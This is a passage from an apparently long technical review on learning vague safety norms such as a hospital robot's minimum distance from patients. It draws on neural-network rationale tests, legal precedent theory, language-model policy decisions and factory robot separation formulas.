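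This leads to a larger margin at higher speeds. Suppose the position error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 cm in slow flight and 10 cm in fast flight (invented figures). If the written limit is 10 cm from a yellow block at any speed, the drone would have to aim for about 15 cm when flying slowly and 26 cm when flying fast to be 95% sure of respecting it.

The program weighs the risk of breaking a rule against flying time, rather than requiring a fixed chance of compliance such as 95%. Each point on a path adds a penalty of *−α ln P*, where *P* is the chance of compliance and *α* sets how much compliance matters. With the value of 2 that Kohaut and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.02 if compliance is 99% certain, 0.21 at 90% and 1.39 at 50%. By choosing *α*, people still decide how much risk the drone may take.

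Three routes connected the landing sites: a short, risky one past the yellow blocks, a longer one over the green blocks, and a still longer one without restrictions. The researchers compared their controller with an earlier planner that had the same rules and map but no estimate of its own errors. Each made 15 flights at 0.2 m/s, 15 at 0.5 m/s and 15 at 1 m/s. The earlier planner always took the short route and crashed into the yellow blocks on 11 of its 45 flights, all of them at the highest speed. The new controller chose its route according to the speed and never crashed.

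Fifteen fast flights without a crash are strong evidence of an improvement over 11 crashes in 15, but they are too few to show that the drone is safe. By the formula used earlier for porters, the true crash rate at that speed could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. The new controller's caution also had a drawback, since at 0.5 m/s it chose a safer route even though the earlier planner completed every flight on the short one. When the drone could choose its own speed, it started fast, slowed down for the green blocks and sped up again afterwards.

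The same arrangement would suit a robot near people. Recordings of the robot's own movements are easy to collect, and whether it strayed by 3 cm or 10 cm can be measured without human judgment. The learned margin helps the robot keep whatever limit it has. If a hospital sets that limit at half a metre and patients need a full metre, a robot with a perfect estimate of its own errors will still consistently come too close.

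## Tests of whether a trained model has learned the right rule

Cho and colleagues could count how often their agents broke the true rule because they had written that rule themselves. A hospital that trains a model on examples of "too close" has no known true rule to check it against. The model can score well on new examples even if its limit is badly wrong. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law have studied this problem since the early 1990s. They write a rule, generate thousands of cases from it, train a model on the cases, and check which parts of the rule the model has learned.

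### A benefit with six conditions

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented a welfare benefit that helps pensioners pay for visits to a spouse in hospital. Applicants qualify if they meet all six conditions:

1. They have reached pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. They have paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. They are married to the patient.
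4. They are not absent from the UK.
5. They have no more than 3,000 pounds in capital.
6. They live within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or beyond 50 miles if the patient is an out-patient.

Bench-Capon trained neural networks on 2,400 cases in which an applicant had to meet six conditions. Twelve facts about the applicant determined the outcome, and Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant ones to see whether they would interfere with learning. Half of the cases met all six conditions. The other 1,200 consisted of six groups of 200, each designed to fail a different condition, with random values for everything else. The networks received the facts and the outcomes but not the conditions. These conditions were sharp, unlike open-textured terms, but Bench-Capon got broadly the same results after blurring them.

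Three networks, with one, two and three layers of intermediate units, correctly classified 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of 2,000 new cases. Bench-Capon then tested them on imaginary applicants aged 0 to 100 who met every condition except possibly the one about age. Two of the networks approved applicants of any age. The three-layer network, the least accurate of the three, did respond to age, but it approved people who were far too young and put the thresholds for men and women 15 years apart instead of five. All three networks approved applicants at any distance from the hospital, whether the patient was an in-patient or an out-patient.

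### How a network can score 99% without two of the conditions

Most of the rejected applicants failed several conditions, so a network could reject them correctly without using every condition. A network that checked only whether the applicant is married to the patient would correctly reject the 200 applicants designed to fail that condition. Bench-Capon assumed that random values fail any given condition half the time, so the network would also reject half of the other 1,000, for a total of 700 out of 1,200.

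If the network checks four conditions, it rejects the 800 applicants designed to fail one of them. Of the remaining 400, one in 16 passes all four checks by chance. The network therefore makes 25 mistakes in 2,400 cases, an accuracy of 99%. Learning the other two conditions could raise its accuracy by only one percentage point.

When every rejected applicant in the test failed exactly one condition, accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%. A network that had fully learned four conditions and ignored two would have scored 83%, so these networks must not have fully learned those four either.

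Bench-Capon then retrained the networks on cases of this kind. The three-layer network never got much above 80%, but the other two learned well. The one-layer network's score on the single-failure test rose from 72.25% to 97.91%, while its score on the ordinary test stayed at 99.25%. It now applied the distance condition almost correctly. It also had the correct five-year gap between men and women, but it treated women as qualifying at 45 and men at 50, both 15 years too early. The ordinary test did not distinguish the old version of the network, which ignored two conditions, from the new one, which used them.

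Bench-Capon also asked which training set real records would resemble. People tend to apply for a benefit only if they have some chance of getting it, so real rejections may often be near misses, which would help a network learn. This assumes that applicants roughly understand the conditions. Complaints about a hospital robot might be less useful, since people are probably most likely to complain when it is close, fast and loud all at once.

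### The same failure with modern networks

In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the experiment with modern software. They trained each type of network 50 times and averaged the results. They also tested the age and distance conditions separately, using applicants who met all the other conditions. The table shows the accuracy of the one-layer networks.

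| Training cases | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

Approving everyone would score 50% on the distance test, so the networks trained on 2,400 ordinary cases had learned essentially nothing about distance. Training on 50,000 ordinary cases helped much less than training on 2,400 cases that each failed a single condition. Anyone who used ordinary accuracy to choose between the two smaller training sets would have picked the wrong one, because networks trained on the ordinary cases scored 99.0% and those trained on the single-failure cases scored 96.1%.

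With the ranges of values in these data, a test can easily miss a wrong threshold. Suppose a network has learned the rule correctly except that it lets women qualify at 45 and men at 50, both 15 years too early. It makes a mistake only when an applicant falls within that 15-year gap and meets the other five conditions, which random values do only 0.7% of the time. This happens in about one ordinary test case in 7,000, so a test with 2,400 cases would probably include no such applicant. In the single-failure test, it happens in about one case in 50.

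With 50,000 single-failure cases, the networks learned the correct age thresholds, 60 and 65. Steging and colleagues also tried a simpler benefit with only the age and distance conditions and no irrelevant facts. There, networks with two or three layers scored at least 98% on both tests, even when trained on ordinary cases.

Programs that learn readable rules can make similar mistakes. *Arguments, rules and cases in law* describes one that was highly accurate on the same benefit but left out the contributions condition. Another program learned a nearly perfect set of rules after an expert explained six of its errors, though its distance threshold was slightly off. Such errors are easier to find in readable rules, because a reader can see that the contributions condition is missing.

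### Blaming people for what they did not cause

Steging and colleagues then used a real law. Under the Dutch Civil Code, people must repair the damage from an unlawful act only if the act is attributable to them, meaning that they were at fault or that the law or common opinion makes them answerable for the cause. Together with the law's other conditions, these requirements involve ten yes-or-no facts, which give 1,024 possible cases.

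Networks trained on 5,000 cases, enough to cover all the possibilities, were almost perfect. Those trained on 500 scored 98 to 99% on the ordinary test. On 128 cases designed to test attribution, they scored 91 to 94%, not much better than the 87.5% that a program would have scored by always saying yes, since the act was attributable in 112 of the cases.

In the other 16 cases, the person had no duty to repair the damage, so the correct output was 0. The three-layer networks gave an average output of 0.875. Steging and colleagues take this to mean that the networks wrongly attributed the act to the person in 14 of the 16 cases (87.5%). The networks' accuracy on the full set of 128 suggests a somewhat lower figure, about 11 of the 16, but by either estimate they mostly ignored the condition.

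The cause is the same as with the pensioners. The person has no duty to repair the damage in 912 of the possible cases, and attribution is the sole reason in only 16 of them. A training set of 500 cases, half of them without a duty, contains about four of these. A network that ignored attribution would still score 99.1% on the ordinary test.

### A rationale test for "too close"

Steging and colleagues turned their approach into a general method. They call the knowledge that justifies a decision its rationale, and they compare their method to unit testing, in which programmers check each part of a program separately. It has three steps:

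1. Measure the model's accuracy in the usual way, and continue if it is high enough.
2. Ask people who know the subject to help design rationale tests, each of which a model can pass only if it has learned one particular condition.
3. Run the tests, and compare the model's outputs with the correct ones.

Suppose a hospital trains a model on 1,000 recordings of a robot passing a patient, and patients labelled half of them "too close". The robot was moving fast in 490 of those 500 recordings and slowly in all the others. A model that uses only speed will classify 99% of the recordings correctly, but it will let a slow robot drive right up to a patient's face.

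In a rationale test, the hospital would keep the speed low, rule out handovers and reduce the distance from three metres to zero in steps of 10 cm. The verdict should change exactly once, from acceptable to too close. The hospital can repeat this for a fast robot, a seated patient and a narrow corridor. To test the handover exception, it can use pairs of passes that differ only in whether the robot is handing over a cup. It can also change something irrelevant, such as the colour of the floor, and check that the verdict stays the same.

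Bench-Capon concluded that people can judge a network's rationale only if they have independent knowledge of the subject. The hospital doesn't know the right distance, but it does know that moving closer can't turn a violation into an acceptable pass, that handovers matter and that floor colour doesn't. To check the learned distance itself, it needs patients to label new passes near the threshold. If the threshold is 10 cm too low, the model will misjudge only the passes that fall within those 10 cm.

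Steging, Renooij and Verheij, in *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, added a fourth step, which is to retrain the model on cases that target its weaknesses. They tested this on artificial cases about the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights. The rule combines five legal issues, which depend on 32 yes-or-no facts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, training on cases that failed only one issue raised the scores for the two hardest issues from 93 to 98 and from 95 to 99.

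The benefit was largest for small training sets, and it remained when the researchers corrupted up to about 30% of the facts. They acknowledge that if experts can write out the whole rule, as they could here, the written rule will do better than a network. The method is therefore most useful when people know some of a rule's conditions but not all of its terms.

### What explanation methods can miss

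Rationale tests take work to design, so software that could show what a network had learned would be useful. Bench-Capon tried running a network backwards to find out which facts affected its output. Two of the 52 irrelevant facts ranked above the applicant's sex. Distance and patient type barely showed up in the results, because an eligible applicant can live at any distance if the patient is of the right type.

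In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij tried two widely used modern methods, LIME and SHAP, on the networks from their replication. LIME makes small changes to a case and fits a simple formula to the resulting changes in the output. SHAP uses an idea from game theory to divide the credit for an output among the inputs.

SHAP exposed the fault in networks trained on 2,400 ordinary cases. Its list of the 20 most influential inputs didn't include sex or patient type, and it showed distance having about as much influence as the irrelevant facts. For networks trained on 50,000 ordinary cases, patient type and distance both ranked high. Sex still ranked low, which is reasonable because it matters only for people aged 60 to 64. SHAP's explanation of these networks looked right, even though they scored just 64% on the distance test. The LIME results that the researchers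 examined agreed with the SHAP results.

Both methods show how much an input matters, but not whether the network uses it correctly. A chart could rank distance as the most important input both for a robot that stops 3 m from a person and for one that stops at 30 cm. A hospital can use such charts to find faults, but it can't rely on them to rule faults out.

### Learning a policy or reasoning from it

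A language model can read the rule, so it may not need to learn it from cases. Researchers can also test this with generated cases. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) used puzzles about witness testimony with known answers, and the leading models of the time often failed even simple ones.

*When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (Han, Kang and colleagues, October 2026) compared learned and reasoned decisions in a Korean language model for customer service. The model received a company's written policy, a customer's request and a list of software tools, and had to choose one of seven actions. These included answering, asking for a missing fact, looking something up with a tool, passing the request to a human and refusing.

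For the kinds of policies it had trained on, the model was right 94.1% of the time when it chose immediately and 93.5% when it reasoned first, a difference too small to be meaningful. Reasoning took a median of 8.9 seconds, compared with 0.085 seconds for choosing immediately. The model was also less consistent when it reasoned, changing its decision after a restart on 3% of requests, compared with 0.3% when it chose immediately.

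To test the model on unfamiliar policies, Han and colleagues created 300 new items. For each item, a hidden program determined the right action from a set of facts, and other language models then wrote the policy and the request without seeing the answer. The model was right 70.7% of the time without reasoning and 88.0% with it.

The items included 30 pairs that work like rationale tests, because the two items in each pair differ in one condition that changes the right action. In one pair, a customer asks about the progress of an insurance claim. The model should look up the claim's status if the notes don't give it, but just answer if the notes show that the documents are under review. The model got both items right in 37% of pairs without reasoning and 80% with it.

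Han and colleagues also tested whether better examples could replace reasoning. They trained some versions of the model on additional pairs of cases that differed in one relevant fact, and others on the same amount of randomly chosen material. Without reasoning, the versions trained on pairs did 17.5 points better at deciding whether to answer or use a tool, and 20 points better at deciding whether to use a tool or first ask the customer to confirm. The extra training did not cover the choice between refusing a request and passing it to a human, and there the gain was only 4.4 points, which could have been due to chance.

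As with the pensioners, contrasting examples helped where they covered the relevant condition. But tool use was also more common in the paired examples than in the random ones, so part of the gain may come from learning to use tools more often in general. Overall, the versions trained on pairs scored 79.2% without reasoning, while the original model scored 88.0% with reasoning.

Without reasoning, the model was often confident and wrong about unfamiliar policies, so its confidence was not a reliable guide to when it would make mistakes. When the researchers let it reason only if its confidence was low, it used reasoning on about half the items and scored 85.7%. Reasoning also helped when other models rewrote the items, but all the results come from one model tested on invented policies.

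A robot in a corridor can't pause for nine seconds at every step. At 0.4 m/s, the speed of the robot in the CALM experiment, a robot travels about 3.6 m in nine seconds. It could instead use a fast learned threshold in familiar situations, and a language model could reason about the written rule in advance whenever the hospital changes it.

Written instructions and examples can work about equally well on real decisions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* gave language models either Bluesky's full moderation policy or a set of typical past decisions. The best model's F1 score on randomly chosen posts was 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with the examples, but using examples cost 2.7 times as much. When two other models had to name the parts of the policy that supported their decisions, 40% of its 177 rules were never cited by either. Some of those rules may not have applied to any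 of the posts, so this doesn't show that the models ignored them. The correct answers came from human judgement, so nobody could generate cases to test each rule separately.

### Learning one term at a time

The hybrid approach avoids some of these failures because people write the conditions themselves. If the network only supplies *d(c)*, it can't drop the exception for handovers or replace distance with speed. Testing is also easier because there is only one learned term to check.

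But if a neural network calculates *d(c)* from camera images, reading the written rule won't reveal any mistakes the network makes. The network might correctly give 0.9 m in every room where the hospital tested it, but 0.4 m when a patient is in a wheelchair, because few wheelchairs appeared in the training data. To find such mistakes, the hospital would need rationale tests for the threshold, varying one feature of the scene at a time.

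A different problem arises when networks learn several terms from verdicts on the whole rule. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) call it a reasoning shortcut when a system gives the right verdicts but its terms don't mean what their names suggest. Their example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If it learns both terms only from whether it should have stopped, its "red light" detector may also respond to pedestrians, and the car will still stop whenever it should. But if someone then adds an exception that lets the car go through a red light in an emergency when no pedestrian is in the way, the car could mistake a pedestrian for a red light and drive on.

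The same can happen with the robot's rule, which finds a violation when the robot is close and not handing anything over. Suppose the output called "close" is on whenever there is no handover, and the output called "handover" is on whenever the robot is far away. The system then reports a violation when there is no handover and the robot is not far away, which is correct, so no test of its verdicts could reveal the swap. But if the hospital later uses the "handover" output to open the robot's gripper, the gripper will open whenever the robot is far from people and drop any cup it is holding.

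*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such swaps to symmetries in the written rules. It presents one program that searches for every alternative meaning the rules allow, and another that adds constraints to eliminate the unintended ones. Labelling each term directly also helps, though Marconato and colleagues note that such labels are usually unavailable. Labels for "too close" would also have to be normative. If a sensor measures distance, then distance needs no labels, and the model can't swap its meaning with that of a handover.

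## Court decisions as examples of what a vague term means

A court decision is a normative label, but the judge also gives reasons for it, and later judges may have to follow it. Caputo describes how decisions make a general rule more specific in this way.

In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) mention an American dispute over whether a dredge was a "vessel". The question was open until 1992, when an appeals court decided that a comparable construction platform was not a vessel. In the dredge case, the court of appeals treated that precedent as settling the matter and did not return to the core meaning of the word. The Supreme Court reversed in 2005 and held that the dredge was a vessel.

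### When an earlier decision settles a new case

The philosopher John Horty developed a formal theory of how precedents constrain later courts. In *Reasoning with Dimensions and Magnitudes* (2019), he extends it to dimensions, features that come in degrees, such as distance and speed. For each dimension, people first say which direction favours which verdict. For the robot, a shorter distance and a higher speed both favour "too close".

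A past decision then binds a new case that is at least as strong for the same verdict on every dimension. Lawyers call this reasoning *a fortiori*, "with even greater reason". If a court held that a pass at distance *d* and speed *v* was too close, it must say the same of any pass at distance *d′* and speed *v′* where

*d′ ≤ d* and *v′ ≥ v*.

For a decision that a pass was acceptable, both signs turn around.

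Suppose a court has held in one case that a robot passing 0.5 m from a patient at 0.3 m/s was too close, and in another that passing 1.2 m away at 0.8 m/s was acceptable. Three new cases then come before the court.

| New pass | Compared with 0.5 m at 0.3 m/s (too close) | Compared with 1.2 m at 0.8 m/s (acceptable) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m at 0.6 m/s | Nearer and faster | Nearer, though slower | Must be too close |
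| 1.5 m at 0.5 m/s | Farther, though faster | Farther and slower | Must be acceptable |
| 0.8 m at 0.5 m/s | Farther, though faster | Nearer, though slower | Open |

The court may decide the open case either way, and its decision will bind other cases. If passes were spread evenly over distances up to 2 m and speeds up to 1 m/s, the first two decisions would settle about half of them. Ruling that a pass at 0.8 m and 0.5 m/s is too close would raise that share to 57%, and ruling it acceptable would raise it to almost 60%.

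The theory also leaves open a pass at 0.4 m and 0.2 m/s, because it is nearer than the first precedent but slower, although most people would probably call it too close. More cases stay open as the number of dimensions grows. If the dimensions are unrelated, a random new case is at least as strong as a given precedent on both of two dimensions a quarter of the time, but on all of ten dimensions only about once in a thousand. A court that considered ten features of a robot's behaviour would therefore need to make a great many decisions before its precedents settled many new cases.

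### Using the judge's reasons

The approach so far considers only the facts of a case and the verdict, which Horty calls the result model. He contrasts it with a reason model, in which the judge's stated reason counts too. Heydari and Leowald illustrate the reason model with Hart's rule against vehicles in the park. In their example, a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because it has a motor and can go fast enough to endanger pedestrians, and that this outweighs its recreational use. A motorized scooter that poses the same danger must then be a vehicle too. A child's tricycle cannot be one, since no reason for banning it applies. An ambulance involves a consideration that the court has never weighed, so the ruling doesn't settle whether it counts as a vehicle.

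The court's stated reason can make a precedent apply to more cases. Suppose the moped was also noisy, but the court didn't rely on that. Under the result model, the precedent doesn't cover a quiet scooter, because the case for banning it is weaker, but under the reason model it does, because the court's stated reason still applies.

Horty found that this advantage disappears when the features are dimensions. Suppose the court in the first robot case, where the robot was 0.5 m away, gave as its reason that the distance was less than 1 m. A later court can still find the pass in the open case acceptable, even though 0.8 m is also less than 1 m, by giving "at least 0.8 m" as its reason. This doesn't contradict the earlier decision, because the earlier robot wasn't that far away. A later court can do this whenever the new case is weaker in any respect, so the two models always agree.

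He explores two repairs. If the earlier rule is about distance, the first requires the later court to base its own rule on something else. The second allows only rules that use salient values, such as whole and half metres, so a court could not invent a limit to fit the case at hand. Under either repair, 0.8 m at 0.5 m/s would be too close. The second requires someone to decide which values are salient.

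### Precedents compared with fitted thresholds

A statistical method would also classify the open case. A standard way to separate two labelled points is to draw the straight line halfway between them. Drawn between the court's two decisions, this line classifies a pass at 0.8 m as too close at 0.5 m/s but acceptable at 0.7 m/s, so a robot could make an unacceptable pass acceptable by speeding up. The error arises because the acceptable pass happened to be the faster one. Horty's theory rules it out because people specify beforehand whether higher speed makes a pass more or less acceptable.

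A learning program can have the same safeguard. Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, treat a body of precedent as a classifier with three outputs: one side wins, the other side wins, or "?" for cases that could go either way. Their classifier must satisfy two-way monotonicity, meaning that strengthening the winning side's case or weakening the loser's never changes the verdict. They work with features that are either present or absent, and prove that a set of decisions is consistent exactly when some classifier of this kind reproduces every decision in the set.

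For the robot, a monotone threshold is a minimum distance that never falls as speed rises. Under the two decisions, this distance must be more than 0.5 m at speeds of 0.3 m/s and above, and at most 1.2 m at speeds of 0.8 m/s and below. A hospital could fit a threshold to its patients' reactions within these limits, and report which of the robot's passes fell in the region that no decision covers.

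Without such a report, a fitted threshold doesn't show which cases a court has settled and which the program is extrapolating to. Precedent, however, can't average out mistakes. If one judge mistakenly rules that passing a person at 1.5 m and 0.2 m/s is too close, nearly every closer pass becomes a violation. One such label among a thousand would hardly change a statistical fit.

*Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) describes a compromise. Two precedents found that stolen information had given a company a competitive advantage. One company had saved $500,000 and 8 months, the other $100,000 and 24 months. Counting money in units of $100,000, both lie on the line

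*4 × money + months = 28*.

A new company has saved $300,000 and 18 months. It saved less money than the first company and less time than the second, so neither precedent binds. But its score of 30 is above the line, so under the scheme it has an advantage. If a court later finds an advantage in a case that scores 26, the line moves down to 26.

Fixing the value of four months at $100,000 lets the scheme settle more cases, but this assumption can fail. In a hypothetical case from the paper, a court finds no advantage in savings of $400,000 and 13 months, which score 29. No straight line that rewards both kinds of saving can fit this decision together with the first two, although all three are consistent under Horty's theory.

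Researchers have also applied the theory to ordinary training data, treating each example as a decided case. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) presents software for this and tests it on several datasets, some of which suited the theory much better than others. Van Woerkom's doctoral thesis, *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (2025), includes a study of COMPAS, a controversial program for predicting whether offenders will commit further crimes.

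Legal cases often have an intermediate step that the simple theory leaves out. For example, a court might first decide whether a handover had begun, and then whether the robot was too close. Critics object that models with such steps don't account for how strongly the facts support the intermediate finding. *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint* (2025) replies that an intermediate finding can itself be a dimension. A robot holding out a cup to a patient who is reaching for it would then be a stronger case of handover than a robot driving up with a cup nobody asked for.

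### When precedents conflict

The eccentric judge's decision contradicts the earlier one that 1.2 m at 0.8 m/s was acceptable. Under the two decisions, a pass at 1.3 m and 0.5 m/s is both too close and acceptable. Horty's models assume that past decisions are consistent. In *When Precedents Clash*, Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024) consider this assumption unrealistic for case law.

Court decisions also include the rank of the court and the date of the decision. In a common law system, a higher court's decisions bind the courts below it, and some courts must also follow their own earlier decisions. A precedent loses its force if a court with the power to overrule it does so, or if the judges decided it in ignorance of a binding precedent, which lawyers call *per incuriam*.

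In the paper's running example, England's High Court has to decide a new case. Three precedents are relevant, two for the plaintiff and one for the defendant. The Supreme Court made the first decision for the plaintiff but later overruled it. The Court of Appeal made the second after the overruling, contrary to the Supreme Court's new position. Under the paper's definitions, neither decision counts, so the defendant should win. A program that took a majority vote of similar cases would produce a decision for the plaintiff.

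*XAI-LAW* (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, 2026) describes two conflicting Italian rulings on whether neck pain is an illness, which affects whether causing it counts as the crime of personal injury. Italy's highest criminal court ruled in 2008 that it is an illness, but a court in Bari ruled in 2022 that it is only pain. Under one traditional maxim, the higher court's ruling prevails, and under another, the later ruling does, so the paper's program reports a contradiction and leaves the decision to a person.

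Most datasets of human labels contain no ranks or dates that could settle a conflict between, say, a nurse and a patient.

### Language models that summarize rulings

Lawyers need a long time to read enough court decisions to learn what a term means. In *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) had language models do this for 16 vague terms in Chinese law. One was "dwelling", which matters because stealing from a dwelling usually carries a heavier sentence than ordinary theft. It isn't obvious whether a dormitory, a tent or a motorhome counts as a dwelling.

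Their system, ATRIE, works in three steps.

1. It searches published judgments for those that cite the right article of law and use the term in the section where the court explains its reasoning.
2. A language model discards judgments that only mention the term. From the others, it extracts the court's reasons and notes whether the court applied the term.
3. A language model turns the reasons into a guide with a general analysis, example cases on both sides, and advice on using discretion.

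The guides drew on 2,642 judgments. The researchers tested the guides by giving a model the facts of other cases and asking it whether the term applied.

| What the model had to help it | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No guide | 71.4% |
| A guide by legal professionals | 72.1% |
| A guide by a language model that saw no cases | 72.4% |
| ATRIE's guide | 75.0% |

The improvement is modest. Courts had applied the term in about two thirds of the test cases, so always answering yes would have scored about 67%. Deleting the example court decisions from ATRIE's guides hurt the model's performance much more than deleting the analysis, which explains the term in general.

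Two legal experts also rated the guides out of 10. They found the professionals' guides more accurate (7.7 against 7.2), but ATRIE's more comprehensive (7.2 against 6.1) and easier to read.

An answer in this test counts as correct if it agrees with the court. In one case, a man stole from a prostitute's home after paying for sex there. The court held that the home wasn't a dwelling because its occupant used it for prostitution and not for family life. With ATRIE's guide, the model reached the same conclusion for similar reasons. Someone who thinks people who work at home deserve the same protection as their neighbours would say that the model had learned the court's mistake.

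The published judgments are also a skewed sample. In those that discussed a term in detail, courts applied it more than ten times as often as they rejected it, possibly because prosecutors bring only strong cases. Luo and colleagues balanced the number of cases with each verdict before writing the guides, but this can't recover the doubtful cases that never reached a court. A hospital that collected only formal complaints about its robot would also miss doubtful cases.

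### Several meanings until the evidence decides

XAI-LAW handles vagueness by keeping several interpretations instead of choosing one. Dovier and colleagues translated parts of the Italian Criminal Code by hand into answer set programming, a logic language in which one program can have several solutions. Their encoding classifies snatching an object from someone as snatch theft, or as robbery if the thief used violence against the person. The difference can depend on how tightly the object was attached to the victim's body, which the law does not quantify.

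The program therefore uses a choice rule, which produces a separate solution for each level of tightness. New evidence, such as a photograph showing a gap between the victim's handbag and waist, removes some of these solutions. Dovier and colleagues suggest that a judge can reasonably accept a conclusion that holds in every remaining solution, but that one that holds in only a few needs more thought.

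A robot could keep both a strict meaning of "handover", which requires the patient to be reaching for the cup, and a loose one, which requires only that the robot be carrying a cup towards the patient. It would come inside the minimum distance only if both meanings allowed it or the patient had agreed. This avoids choosing a meaning too early, but people still have to list the possible meanings, and a case of open texture may fit none of them.

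The handbag example also shows how easily a formal rule can be written incorrectly. The printed constraint removes the levels below 2, but elsewhere the paper assigns level 4 to a pair of earrings it describes as tightly attached. On that scale, a gap should remove the high levels, so the constraint appears to be reversed. A language model did worse when the researchers asked it to encode the same idea, defining tight attachment as the moment when the thief gains control of the object.

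XAI-LAW can also learn rules from earlier judgments using inductive logic programming, as the care robot Hal does. Most sets of articles had about 22 judgments, and the largest had 70. It learned from one judgment that slapping another person counts as causing them damage. When people had written 11 candidate rules in advance, learning took 0.2 seconds. When the program built its own list of almost 94,000 candidates, learning took nine minutes, and for some sets of articles this approach would have run out of memory. Dovier and colleagues report these times but no accuracy on new cases.

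Earlier judgments don't bind Italian courts, so the program marks every conclusion that relies on a learned rule. A hospital could likewise label each of its robot's limits as either written by people or inferred from cases.

### Aligning AI systems with rules and cases

Developers who give a language model a principle such as "be fair" face the same difficulty as legislators, because the model will interpret "fair" in its own way. Caputo proposes that people who help choose a model's principles should also judge cases. When someone supports a principle, a language model would generate examples of how it might apply, and the person would mark the ones that match what they meant.

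The cases might also reveal agreement between people who prefer different principles. Caputo takes this idea from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement". One nurse might object to a robot passing at 0.8 m because it frightens patients, and another because it blocks the way to the alarm. They can agree that the robot came too close without settling which reason matters more.

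Caputo has not tested the proposal and points out several problems. A model asked for examples may produce mostly typical ones, which reveal least about where a term stops applying. Someone also has to decide which judgements become precedents and how much weight each one gets. Unlike judges, members of the public answering a survey have no duty to try to keep their decisions consistent with earlier ones. A program could use Horty's theory to find contradictory answers and ask about them again.

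Other researchers are working on similar combinations. Thoelke (2024), in *Towards a generalized Reason model*, considers Horty's reason model a suitable middle way between writing norms by hand and learning them from data. Canavotto (2023), in *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, presents a hybrid approach that builds up norms gradually. The Vienna research fund WWTF describes a project by Horty and two colleagues to derive complex norms for AI systems from simple decisions.

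### Terms that delegate a decision

The methods above assume that decisions can reveal what a vague term means. But Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, argue that legislators use some terms, such as "reasonable" and "fair", to give courts discretion, so that a judge can reach a just result in circumstances the legislature did not foresee. They write that looking up more documents won't help a machine apply such a term, because no reference material covers every context. Dividing the task among several AI agents won't help either, because the term doesn't break down into well-defined factors.

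If a law required robots to keep "a reasonable distance", a threshold fitted to court decisions would predict how courts will rule, but applying it would not be the same as exercising the discretion that the law gave the courts. This is a good reason to let courts depart from the threshold and to let people challenge it. A robot still needs a threshold, because it has to stop somewhere before any judge has considered the case.

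Judges must decide a case even when the law is unclear. A robot must also choose in unclear cases, because even standing still has consequences, so it needs a default. Courts have a similar default for unproven facts, the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is insufficient. A hospital could put the burden on the robot, so that it keeps back or asks unless a past decision clearly permits it to approach. In an emergency, the robot would have to approach unless a past decision clearly forbids it.

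### What software can prove about a vague law

Heydari and Leowald argue that open texture limits formal verification of law but does not make it pointless. In the system they propose, a language model translates laws into a formal language, and a small separate program checks the result. What this program can prove depends on the kind of question.

Some legal questions, such as how to calculate a deadline or a tax, don't allow competing interpretations. In German law, a one-month period starting from an event on 31 January ends on the last day of February, and a deadline that falls on a weekend moves to the next working day. Software can prove that a calculation follows the formalized rules for every possible date.

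For open-textured questions, the checker can check only the structure of the argument. One test of whether the US Congress may regulate an activity has five factors, including whether the activity is "economic in nature". The checker can verify that an analysis covers all five in the right order, but it can't verify the answers. In the robot's case, software could prove that a threshold is consistent with every past decision, but not that 0.8 m at 0.5 m/s is too close.

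Heydari and Leowald expect the provable part to grow as courts decide more cases. For example, after the Supreme Court ruled on growing marijuana for personal medical use, lower courts no longer had to ask whether that was economic activity. This is plausible for situations that recur, but the growth isn't steady. The settled answer about the dredge was later reversed, and new machines bring cases that no court has considered.

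They also acknowledge that a flawless proof about a rule is useless if the rule was translated wrongly, as the handbag constraint shows, and that they have not yet compared their design with other legal AI systems.

Courts will also be slow to produce precedents about robots, because few patients will sue over a robot coming 20 cm too close. A hospital that wants precedents on "too close" would have to create its own. For instance, a panel of patients and staff could rule on complaints, record the robot's distance and speed each time, and explain any decision that departs from an earlier one.

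## Distance limits already in force in factories and on roads

A learned minimum distance has to be judged against the limits that factories and roads already use, which people set without learning them from examples. Experts computed most of these limits from speeds, reaction times and braking. A hospital could use the same physics for its robot, but physics only partly determines what is too close.

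### The formula for factory robots

Many factories let a robot arm work at full speed until a person comes within a certain distance, when it must slow down or stop. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, gave a formula for this distance in a technical specification called ISO/TS 15066. According to *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing*, the formula aims to stop the robot before an approaching person can touch it. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, give it as

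*S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr*.

- *Sh* is how far the person can move while the robot reacts and stops. A fixed value assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s.
- *Sr* is how far the robot moves before it begins to brake.
- *Ss* is how far it moves while braking.
- *C*, the intrusion distance, is how far a hand or another body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
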